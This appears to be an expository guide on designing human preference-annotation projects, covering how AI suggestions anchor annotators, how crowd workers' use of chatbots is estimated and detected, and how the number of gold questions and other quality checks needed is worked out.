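A developer may want an AI model to help annotators compare long responses. The annotation screen could show which response a model prefers, a score for each, a list of errors, or web pages for checking facts. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a large preference-data project, the guidelines for human annotators covered the use of language models and web search. Some annotators consult AI against the rules, but when the project supplies the help, the developer decides what annotators see and when.

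### Why careful annotators follow suggestions

In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which people's numerical estimates move towards a number they have just seen, even if it is uninformative. According to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), the proposed explanation is that people start from that number and don't adjust far enough away from it.

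Suppose an annotator sees that a model prefers the page-long answer to the tenant. An annotator who wants to save effort selects that answer and moves on. A diligent one reads the agreement and both responses, but starts out favoring the long answer and looks for a reason to disagree with the model. If the responses are close in quality, the diligent annotator may not find a strong enough reason, and both annotators then record the same label. A check on whether they read the responses would catch only the first.

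In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this pull in an experiment with 410 people from Prolific, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main task was to tag 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about vaccines and support during the pandemic. The 20 possible tags included family and friends as a motive for vaccination. Five annotators tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

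One group saw no suggestions. Three others saw GPT-4's tags, each in a different form:

- a line of suggested tags below the quote
- the same line, with AI named as the source
- tags already highlighted in the answer form

Majorities of annotators chose only 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed when they couldn't see the suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they could, depending on the form. Unanimous agreement with a proposed tag rose from 8% to 38% when the form highlighted the tags in advance. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccination. The tag for people who based their decision on data applied to four quotes in the unaided group and to 19 in the group that saw a plain list of suggestions.

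Annotators who saw suggestions averaged 66 to 79 seconds per quote, compared with 54 for the unaided group, although they may have spent some of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also reported more confidence in their answers. About 12% of answers to the check questions were wrong, with no significant difference between the groups. A developer who monitored only speed and these checks would have seen no sign of a problem.

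Some of the shift may be an improvement, since it is easy to overlook a relevant tag among 20. Majority voting also makes the suggestions' effect on each annotator look larger than it is. If five annotators each independently accept a proposed tag 45% of the time, a majority accepts it 41% of the time. If each accepts it 70% of the time, a majority accepts it 84% of the time. Adding more annotators per quote would widen the gap between those majority rates.

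### Expertise and pay don't remove the pull

An earlier study, *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), found a similar effect among experts. Four specialists in international policy assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each worked on one transcript unaided and on another with GPT-4's topics already marked. The table gives their agreement with GPT-4 as Cohen's kappa, where 100 again means perfect agreement.

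| Expert | Agreement unaided | Agreement with suggestions | Words per minute unaided | Words per minute with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2 | 68.9 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 70.7 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 59.6 | 62.2 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 29.0 | 84.4 | Interrupted | Interrupted |

Average agreement rose from 43.9 to 71.5, and the three experts with usable times worked 133.5% faster. However, the third expert worked almost four times as fast with little change in agreement, while the first barely sped up and agreed much more. If suggestions only led people to skip the reading, we would expect the experts who sped up most to show the largest gains in agreement. Four experts are too few to settle the matter, especially as each read different transcripts in the two conditions.

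The suggestions also seem to have discouraged the experts from adding topics of their own. For every 100 topics GPT-4 assigned, unaided experts assigned about 31 that it had not, while experts who saw its suggestions assigned about 19 (calculated from the precision and recall that Choi and colleagues report). If the suggestions had only reminded experts of topics they had overlooked, that number would not have fallen. In an earlier stage, two experts drew up a list of 12 topics with GPT-4's help, while two who worked unaided listed 27. The final list of 20 included five that GPT-4 had missed, among them policing and surveillance.

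Paying for accuracy may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 annotators checked emissions figures, supposedly extracted by AI, against tables from company reports. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. Attitudes towards AI mattered more, and annotators who viewed it favourably missed more of its errors. Annotators caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for a valid figure.

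Effort still played some part, since annotators rejected fewer figures when they had to type in a replacement. The bonus may also have been too small or too hard to win. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that a redesigned incentive significantly reduced over-reliance on AI advice among 180 participants. A developer who shows suggestions should therefore make rejecting one as easy as accepting it, but should not expect this to remove the tendency to accept them.

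### Estimating how many suggestions annotators adopt

A simple mixture gives a rough size for the pull. Suppose annotators adopt the suggestion in a share f of their judgements and otherwise agree with the model as often as they would unaided:

agreement with suggestions = f + (1 − f) × unaided agreement

Putting in the averages from Choi and colleagues gives

f = (0.715 − 0.439) / (1 − 0.439) ≈ 0.49

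By this estimate, the experts adopted about half the suggestions, including some they would have agreed with anyway. The calculation assumes that they either copied a suggestion completely or ignored it, and that the transcripts in the two conditions were equally hard. The calculation also assumes that chance agreement stayed the same, because kappa subtracts it. The estimates for the four experts are 0.38, 0.54, 0.06 and 0.78, so the average may not describe any of them well.

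The same mixture inflates a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model picks the better response in 70% of pairs, and unaided annotators always do. If annotators see the model's choice first and f is 0.49, the model matches 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.70, or 85%, of their labels. A rival model that is right in 75% of pairs, with mistakes unrelated to the first model's, agrees with the first model on 60% of pairs. The rival matches 0.49 × 0.60 + 0.51 × 0.75, or 68%, of the same labels, so it appears 17 points worse than the first model when it is actually 5 points better.

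Schroeder and colleagues found inflation of this kind. They graded GPT-4 by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model proposes tags that people reject or misses tags that people choose. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from unaided annotators and 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. A Llama model's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions.

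In training data, the pull of a suggestion can reverse the majority preference. If 60% of careful annotators prefer response A but the screen recommends B, A gets only 0.51 × 60%, or 31%, of the labels. These errors all favour the responses the model suggests, so a reward model can learn them just as it learns a shortcut that annotators share. When labels are meant to record what people like, the safest choice is to show no suggestion.

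### Critiques and evidence

The case for assistance is strongest when a response contains errors that annotators would otherwise miss. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), unaided annotators found something to criticise in 54% of a model's answers. Annotators who saw model-written critiques did so in 78% and took only slightly longer. Their average rating of the answers fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

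It is hard to tell how much of that fall reflects better judgement. The largest increase was in minor criticisms, and annotators edited only 15% of the model's critiques that they used. A list of small faults could make a good answer look bad. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people write more comprehensive critiques with a model's help. People and the model together invented fewer problems than the model alone, but people working unaided also invented far fewer than the model did. When annotators compare two responses, the developer should at least have the model critique both, since criticizing only one comes close to telling annotators which one to prefer.

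Showing annotators evidence without a verdict is more promising. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested nine forms of assistance on people judging whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the AI assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time.

People shown search results and selected quotations were right on 79.3% of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly, up from 71.3% unaided. Their accuracy on the sentences it had misjudged did not change significantly (64.0%, against 61.5% unaided). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 86% where the assistant was right but significantly lowered it where the assistant was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing two opposing arguments neither helped nor hurt.

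Showing annotators evidence suits the factual part of a comparison. In the tenant example, the screen could show the early termination clause next to the two responses. This would help an annotator notice that one response cites the wrong clause, without recommending either response. A model can still mislead people by selecting one-sided evidence, so annotators need access to the full agreement.

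The benefit may not last as annotators gain practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of people, who were by then more practiced, unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped significantly on the difficult sentences, and the assistant's full output, with verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate than they were unaided. A developer who tests assistance in a pilot should therefore test it again once annotators are experienced.

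*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) followed up this work with questions that ranged from specialist knowledge to detecting deception. On the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, people saw its two most likely answers with short explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the model's own 37.7%. They gained 17.4 points where the model was right, but their 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant. They had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, which is little help to a developer who needs people to catch the model's errors.

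Both studies used questions with known answers. Many preference questions have no known answer, and for those nobody can check whether assistance has improved the annotator's judgement or only changed it.

### Asking for a judgement first

A developer can also have annotators record their own choice before they see the model's suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's suggestions immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis.

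When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second 65%. Almost all the difference came from findings on which radiologists often disagree. This suggests that close pairs of responses are also the most vulnerable to anchoring. Judging first took no longer, with both groups averaging just over three minutes per X-ray.

The drawback is that people who have already committed to an answer rarely change it. The second group revised only about 5% of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's, even though the AI was more accurate than they were overall. The rate was somewhat higher in *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (Wang, Karwankar and colleagues, 2026), where 18 participants labelled social media posts as relevant or irrelevant before seeing an AI's labels, then changed about 16% of their labels that conflicted with the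 AI's.

Annotators' confidence in their first label helps predict whether they will change it after seeing the model's suggestion. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42%. This pattern is useful only if confident annotators are more often right, so a developer should record confidence with the first label and compare it with accuracy on gold questions.

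The interface should save the annotator's first label before it reveals the suggestion. Wu found that annotators failed to detect swapped preferences, so it would be unwise to rely on their memory of what they first chose. If the interface saves the labels from before and after the suggestion, the developer can train on the first and use any change to find possible mistakes.

Annotators need not see the model's suggestion. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo that labelled what short sentences in 11 languages imply about the speaker. A mention of grandchildren, for example, implies that the speaker is elderly. Annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's output. A senior expert then reviewed selected disagreements between annotator and model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was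 clear evidence against it. The model helped find some cases that people had overlooked.

Such a review can bring back a weaker pull towards the model's label. When there are only two possible labels, correcting a disputed label always changes it to the model's, and mistakes that the annotator and the model share go unexamined. The Duolingo project also audited labels at random, which can catch some shared mistakes. Mixing disputed and undisputed items without telling the reviewer which are which should reduce the pull further.

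### Measuring the pull

If annotators see suggestions, the developer can hide them on a random sample of items and compare the results. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2025), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, had 18 people mark events in surveillance videos, each labelling five videos with suggestions and five without. Suggestions cut the average time by 23% and made annotators more consistent with each other, but the variety of labels hardly changed. The suggestions seem mainly to have standardised where events began and ended, which may be harmless. An overall agreement score would not have distinguished this effect from a loss of real differences in opinion.

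A control sample for preference labels can be fairly small. Suppose unaided annotators choose the model's favourite 60% of the time, and those who see its suggestion do so 80% of the time. The formula then gives an f of 0.5. With 400 unaided labels and many more assisted ones, the margin of error on f is about 0.06, provided that no annotator supplies a large share of the sample. The project needs labels for those items anyway, so the control sample adds only whatever time the suggestions would have saved.

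A pilot with randomly chosen suggestions can show whether annotators agree with the model because it gives them useful information, which a control sample can't show. Half the annotators see a recommendation for response A, and the other half see one for response B on the same pair. If A gets 80% of the labels in the first group and 31% in the second, the 49-point difference is the share who followed an uninformative recommendation. The developer should keep these labels out of the training data and tell the annotators afterwards that the recommendations were random.

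## Handling annotators who use AI to do the work

If an annotator gives the prompt and both responses to a chatbot and submits its choice, the label records the chatbot's preference rather than the human preference the developer paid for. The developer doesn't know which model the annotator used and can't hide its suggestions on some items to measure their influence, as it could if the project itself showed annotators a model's suggestions.

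### How many people use AI for paid tasks

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made the first estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to do their tasks. In June 2023, they paid 44 people on Mechanical Turk $1 per summary to condense abstracts of medical papers into about 100 words. They then trained a classifier on human summaries from a 2019 study and 320 summaries generated with ChatGPT. The classifier marked 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) as AI-written at an ordinary threshold and 15 (33%) at a stricter one.

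Keystroke records supported the stricter result. The classifier labeled all five summaries that people had typed in full as human-written. Another 13 summaries were pasted but had little text in common with the original abstract, which suggests that they came from somewhere else. The classifier flagged ten of these as AI-written. But with only 46 summaries in total, the true share written with AI could be from about 20% to 61%. The task also suited AI unusually well, because summarizing an abstract is laborious for a person and easy for ChatGPT.

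In the follow-up, which Communications of the ACM published in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, 161 people on Prolific did a similar task a few weeks after the first study. An estimated 33% to 35% of them used AI.

More recent figures vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones in the summer of 2025, with several questions that required written answers. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk because they admitted using AI or their copying and pasting suggested it, although both groups earned the equivalent of $15 an hour. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some may have been working together.

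Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using AI. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing some cases. Nine of the 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill in the survey.

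All of these estimates are for written text. There seems to be no published estimate for comparison labels, where the rate of AI use could be higher or lower. AI saves annotators less writing when they only have to click on a choice, but it also saves them the reading, which takes up much of their time.

Xu and Malkin found that only 67% of suspected AI users passed a multiple-choice comprehension question, compared with 91% of the others, even though every chatbot they tried answered it correctly. The suspected users had probably clicked on an answer themselves without reading properly. An annotator who uses AI to write comments may therefore still be choosing labels without it, and choosing them carelessly.

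### More agreement, less information

Suppose five annotators each pick the better response in 75% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on about 63% of pairs, and the majority is right on about 90%. If all five instead copy the same chatbot's choices, and the chatbot is also right 75% of the time, they agree on every pair, but the majority is right on only 75%. A developer who measures quality by agreement would prefer the worse dataset.

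In a check of preference labels for 300 prompts, *TaP* (2025) found that AI annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. Comparing annotators with experts may also fail to expose AI use. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that AI models agreed with human coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, while crowd workers agreed with the coders less. Ranking crowd workers by their agreement with such coders could therefore put the AI users at the top.

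A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that a set of related votes is worth. Let σ² be the variance of one vote and ρ (rho) the average correlation between two annotators' errors. The average of n votes then has a variance of (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ), while the average of m independent votes has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

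m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With five votes and a correlation ρ of 0.3, the effective number of votes is 5/2.2, or about 2.3. Each added annotator helps less than the one before, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between errors | Five votes count as | Twenty votes count as | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
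| 0.44 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formula can also be used to estimate how many votes are lost to AI use. Suppose a share a of annotators copy the same chatbot, which is wrong as often as a person, and everyone else makes unrelated errors. Two annotators chosen at random both copy it with probability a², so ρ is a². If a third of annotators copy, ρ is 0.11 and five votes count as 3.5. If 55% do, ρ is 0.3. At the 84% that Xu and Malkin found on Mechanical Turk, five votes would count as 1.3.

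Having annotators use different chatbots helps little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers choose the better response in 1,000 pairs from RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.44, so the nine votes were worth only two independent ones. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single model on 95.5%. On another task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the nine models' unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Human errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on tasks of that kind are worth four to six independent ones.

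*SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models are more strongly correlated. A more accurate model makes fewer errors in total, but this helps little when the developer wants to know what people like.

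The formula also leaves out the direction of the errors. In Kohli's test on response pairs, all nine models leaned towards the response labelled A, despite an instruction meant to prevent this. Randomising the order removes that bias, but not a shared preference for certain kinds of answer. If 60% of careful annotators prefer response A, but a third of all annotators copy a chatbot that prefers B, only 40% of the labels will favour A.

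AI use does not always make the work worse. In the follow-up study's experiments, summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31% for the rest. But they also scored higher on a measure of similarity to one another, at 45.6% against 27.1% for the human-written ones. When a comparison depends on facts, a chatbot may well do better than a hurried annotator. But a developer who wants a model's judgement can ask the model directly, which is cheaper and shows which labels came from it. *Skywork-Reward-V2* collected AI labels this way, using an adapted version of its human annotators' guidelines.

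### Detection and dismissal

A contractor on the OpenAI projects that Cox investigated in September 2026 called AI use "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. The dismissed contractor who had wanted "a little boost" shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

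An internal document told reviewers of contractors' work not to use AI detectors, because the tools are unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue. According to Cox's sources, signs of AI use include repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and very quick work.

Caution about detectors is sensible, because GPTZero recognized only six of the ten ChatGPT-written summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues gave it. Speed is also a poor guide. People who admitted using AI in the follow-up took 22% less time than the others, but Xu and Malkin's suspected users took longer, with a median of ten minutes against six, although that difference was not statistically significant. Repetitive words and dashes can appear only in written comments, not in a preference label, which is a single click.

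Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, developed a test that needs only the labels. The developer has an AI model label the same pairs and groups the pairs by the model's answer. Within each group, the test measures how often two annotators agree on the same pair, then subtracts how often one annotator's answer on a pair matches the other's answer on a different pair.

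Suppose an AI model prefers the first response in each of 100 pairs. Two careful annotators each choose the first response in 70 of those pairs, and they agree on 80 pairs. If we compared one annotator's answers with the other's answers on different pairs, they would match 58% of the time. The score is the difference between these two rates, so the careful annotators score 0.80 − 0.58, or 0.22. Two annotators who copy the AI agree on every pair, but their answers also always match across different pairs, so they score 0. The test thus rewards annotators for noticing something about a pair that the AI's answer doesn't reveal.

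Zhang and colleagues tried this test on MultiPref by replacing some annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or mostly gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen real annotator outscored a randomly chosen cheat 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. However, the developer's labels also came from GPT-4, and the test removes less of the agreement due to copying when the developer and the annotators use different models.

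Even this test would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 80 of 1,000 annotators copy AI, and the scores of copiers and non-copiers form bell curves of equal width. With the 85% figure, a cut-off midway between the two averages would catch about 61 of the 80 copiers and wrongly flag about 213 of the other 920 annotators. More than three quarters of those flagged would be innocent. The innocent would probably include honest people with unusual tastes, who get low scores because they seldom agree with anyone.

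These mistakes can cost people their income. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had seen AI use. Of these, 17 rejected submissions, 17 blocked workers and seven withheld payment. Most had relied on writing style or speed to detect AI use. On the OpenAI projects, reviewers must not tell contractors why they suspect AI, since that would make its use easier to hide. But contractors can't answer evidence they don't know about, so a project with this rule needs to let them appeal to someone who has seen the full record.

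A developer can also exclude a label without punishing the annotator. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) had people label posts about well-being. It banned AI, blocked automated browser tools, flagged items where someone selected and copied the text, and left the flagged labels out of the final dataset. A developer can exclude labels on fairly weak evidence, still pay for the work, and dismiss annotators only when the evidence is strong.

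### Records of how people work

Process records, such as keystrokes, copying and time spent on each item, give reviewers more evidence than the label alone. They also show whether an annotator opened both responses. But copying text doesn't prove AI use, since an annotator might be looking up a word or translating a sentence.

A project that records more about its annotators can also leak more about them. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits within weeks of a data breach at a third party. The breach allegedly exposed contractors' recorded interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of their computers. Screenshots taken in someone's home can capture bank statements or medical messages.

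Recording only what happens on the annotation page avoids most of this risk. The project should tell annotators what it records, as Xu and Malkin did in their consent form, and delete the records once it has settled any disputes. These limits will let some AI use go unnoticed, but full surveillance would also miss some and would drive away people who have other work.

### Rules, obstacles and better conditions

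Asking people not to use AI takes little effort and seems to help if the request is explicit. The follow-up randomly assigned 720 people on Prolific to nine combinations of requests and obstacles. A direct request, combined with showing the abstract as an image so people couldn't copy the text, reduced estimated AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Asking people to do their best to write "in your own words" had little effect. In Xu and Malkin's survey on Prolific, suspected AI users fell from four in 50 to none when the instructions asked people not to use AI, although a difference that small could be due to chance.

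Neither study tested whether giving a reason makes the request more effective, but adding one takes only a sentence. The instructions could say that the project already has AI labels and needs to know where people disagree with them. They should also give examples of what is allowed. The reviewers on the OpenAI projects are not allowed to use even Grammarly or AI translation, and annotators are unlikely to guess that they could lose their job for using a spelling tool.

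Technical obstacles have worse side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants might still have used AI. They also found that 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy, perhaps because some people had switched from AI to carelessness. That might even be better for a reward model, since random labels do less harm than a shared bias, but the developer would still be paying for useless labels. Disabling copying also removes one of the main signs of AI use, and showing text as an image shuts out annotators who rely on screen readers.

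Better pay and more time should make annotators less tempted to use AI, especially where the time limit is too short for the reading. There is little evidence that higher pay alone helps. Xu and Malkin offered the same rate on both platforms and found ten times as much suspected AI use on one as on the other, so the choice of platform probably matters more than a modest raise. More interesting tasks might do more for annotators who, like the dismissed contractor, find the work pointless.

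Short interviews suit comparison labels because they test the annotator's judgement directly. A reviewer reopens two or three recent pairs and asks the annotator what decided each choice. Someone who compared the two answers to the tenant should be able to explain why the cited clause mattered. If the reviewer and annotator both earn $50 an hour, a ten-minute interview costs about $17, or $3,300 for 200 annotators. Published evidence on how well the interviews work seems to be lacking, and they could disadvantage people who are nervous or speaking a second language. It is better to hold them as routine conversations with every annotator than to question only those under suspicion.

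### A supervised sample

Supervising annotators in an office or on a monitored call gives the strongest assurance that a person made the choice. One researcher surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred a small in-house group with regular random checks. Supervising a large project would be expensive, but a small supervised sample can show how much copying happens in the rest.

The calculation is the same as for suggestions that the project supplies. Suppose supervised annotators agree with a popular chatbot on 70% of pairs, and similar people working at home agree with it on 76% of the same pairs. If the difference comes from copying, the copied share of the home labels is (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 20%. With 2,000 supervised labels and many more from home, the margin of error on that share is about five percentage points. At six minutes per label and $50 an hour, the supervised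 sample costs $10,000 plus supervision, and its labels can be used for training. The estimate will be too low if annotators use chatbots that often disagree with the one the developer chose, and too high if supervision itself changes how people judge. But the developer can use it to decide whether stricter controls are worth their cost, without accusing anyone.

### Permission with disclosure

A project can also allow some AI use and ask annotators to report it. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 61 of the 120 researchers who answered a question about acceptable use described situations where partial use might be acceptable, such as polishing language or checking facts. In a preference project, annotators could use AI to translate a passage or find the relevant clause in the tenant's agreement, but not to choose between the responses. They would note beside each label which tool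 they used and for what, so that the developer could compare the AI-assisted labels with the others.

Whether annotators disclose AI use depends on whether they believe admitting it will hurt them. In the follow-up study, only 11 of 31 people with strong signs of AI use admitted it. None of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants did, even though they were told that their answer wouldn't affect their pay. People may be more open when the rules allow what they did, but they will soon stop reporting it if the project quietly gives less work to those who do.

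## Checking annotators' work and tying pay to the checks

Asking annotators how they worked helps only if they answer honestly, so most projects also test them. A developer can insert gold questions, whose answers it already knows, and attention checks, which tell the annotator which answer to give. It can also have an expert label some of the same items and count how often the expert and the annotator agree. Or it can repeat an item and see whether the annotator gives the same answer.

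### What each check measures

Passing an attention check shows only that an annotator saw the instruction. Someone who skims will often notice a sentence that doesn't belong, follow it and go back to skimming.

Gold questions test whether an annotator gets easy items right. They have to be easy because a developer can be sure of the answer only if careful people rarely disagree about it. An annotator can therefore pass by skimming, or by using a shortcut that happens to favor the right response. Liu, Cai and colleagues give two similar answers to "What is the history of the bed?" as an example of a pair that would make a bad gold question. Someone who picks the "wrong" one may just have different tastes.

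Agreement with an expert depends on taste as well as effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that an annotator with effort level η agrees with the expert at a rate of (1 + cη)/2, where c is higher when the pairs are clearer and when the annotator's tastes are closer to the expert's. With c = 0.3, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8) agrees 62% of the time. A fully attentive annotator (η = 1) with less typical tastes, for whom c is 0.2, looks worse because they agree only 60% of the time.

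Repeated items avoid this problem because they compare annotators only with themselves. But they measure stability, and someone who follows any fixed rule is perfectly stable. Someone who remembers their earlier answer also looks stable, which is a reason to space the repeats widely. Careful annotators can also fail this check. In the formula from Liu, Wang and colleagues, δ is the share of attentive items on which the annotator has no settled view and effectively guesses. A fully attentive annotator with δ = 0.28 gives matching answers 86% of the time, the same rate as one with δ = 0.1 who guesses through inattention on a fifth of the items.

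### How many items each check needs

Suppose a developer wants to tell a fully attentive annotator (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of the items (η = 0.8), with a 5% chance of error each way. If the two annotators pass a check at rates p₁ and p₀, the number of items needed is roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + √(p₀(1 − p₀))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. If fully attentive annotators never fail an item, the developer only needs enough items that the other annotator has less than a 5% chance of a perfect score.

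| Check | Pass rate at η = 1 | Pass rate at η = 0.8 | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions with certain answers | 100% | 90% | 29 |
| Repeated items, δ = 0.1 | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Attention checks that skimmers notice 90% of the time | 100% | 99% | About 300 |
| Agreement with an expert, c = 0.3 | 65% | 62% | About 2,800 |

At six minutes per item, assessing one annotator on 2,800 items would take an expert 280 hours. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, a company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the annotation, and would then need a way to assess them.

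Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated how well any test of an annotator's labels could do, even if it used the exact probability that careful people would prefer each response. On three public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, such a test would need 100 to 500 labels to reduce errors to a reasonable level. On a fourth, Skywork, it would need far fewer because most pairs have a clear winner.

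A simple count of agreements treats all pairs alike, although a perfect test would give most weight to clear ones. A developer can get some of the same benefit by sending the expert only clear pairs. If an attentive annotator and the expert would each pick the better response 95% of the time, c rises to 0.81 and about 190 items are enough. Clear pairs labeled by an expert are nearly the same as gold questions.

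The figure of 110 repeated items may be too high. The formula treats each repeated item as attended to either both times or neither time. If attention the second time is instead independent of attention the first time, an annotator with η = 0.8 attends both times to only 64% of the repeated items. The annotator's two answers then match on 79% of all repeated items, and about 40 repeats would be enough.

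The 29 gold questions, however, allow no mistakes. If careful annotators get 1% of gold questions wrong, a quarter of them will make at least one mistake in 29. Allowing two mistakes solves this, but the developer then needs 57 questions to keep both error rates below 5%.

Many annotators don't label enough items for any of these tests to work. A developer can still catch the worst cases with only a few checks. Someone who guesses on everything has a 3% chance of getting all five gold questions right.

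*CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project of this kind, in which people judged how offensive tweets were. Each batch of 40 questions contained one attention check, two repeated items and two tweets with obvious answers. The researchers deleted any batch in which the annotator got at least two of these five wrong, which removed 12% of the data. If each of the five had two possible answers, this rule would delete 81% of the batches from someone who guessed on every item, 37% from someone who guessed on half of them and 8% from someone who guessed on a fifth.

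### Choosing gold questions with a reward model

Experts can write gold questions, but this is slow. Liu, Cai and colleagues propose using a reward model to choose them from the unlabelled data. The model estimates the probability that people prefer each response, and the developer keeps the pairs whose estimates are furthest from 50%. These pairs should have clear answers, and since they come from the same data as the other items, annotators can't easily spot them.

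Liu, Cai and colleagues tried this on six datasets. In most of them, when the model chose between the responses in the 10% of pairs it was most certain about, its choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time. That is good, but an answer key needs to be more accurate. If one gold answer in 20 were wrong, a perfectly careful annotator would have only a 23% chance of a perfect score on 29 questions. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest having experts check the model's selection.

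They then compared gold questions with attention checks in an experiment with 90 people from Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were checks. Half the participants saw two gold questions selected using a reward model. The others saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select. Everyone could earn a bonus worth half their base pay by getting both checks right.

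Among people who saw gold questions, those who got both right were correct on 92.2% of the other seven pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The gap was 11 points for gold questions and 7 for attention checks, and Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that gold questions identify good annotators better.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each person labelled only seven ordinary pairs. The observed difference between the two gaps was four points, and chance alone could easily change it by five, even if half the people in each group had failed the checks, the split that would give the most precise comparison.

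One of the attention checks also conflicted with the main instruction, which was to choose the safer response. The prompt asked how to make an ex-partner feel bad on social media, and an added sentence told annotators to select the response that explained how. Anyone who followed the main instruction failed the check. An attention check should never ask for an answer that contradicts the guidelines.

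### How one large project checked its annotators

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes the checks used for Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons. The 3,603 annotators lived in five countries and earned $28 to $90 an hour. They chose between four responses and were told to follow only their own opinions, so checking their choices against an expert's would have been meaningless.

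Annotators began with ten training tasks. The project called 9.4% of the tasks in this phase attention tests, although they were very easy gold questions. In one, the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project. Only one response was an essay, and the others were about booking a cruise, a recipe and a joke. The project removed annotators who failed two or more of these. It also held back each group of 500 annotators until the group had passed at least 85% of its tests.

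These rules allow a fair amount of guessing. Ten tasks contain about one test on average, so even someone who guessed on every task would rarely fail two tests during training. Guessers also pass one test in four, so if a fifth of a group guessed on everything and the rest passed every test, the group would score exactly 85% and could move on.

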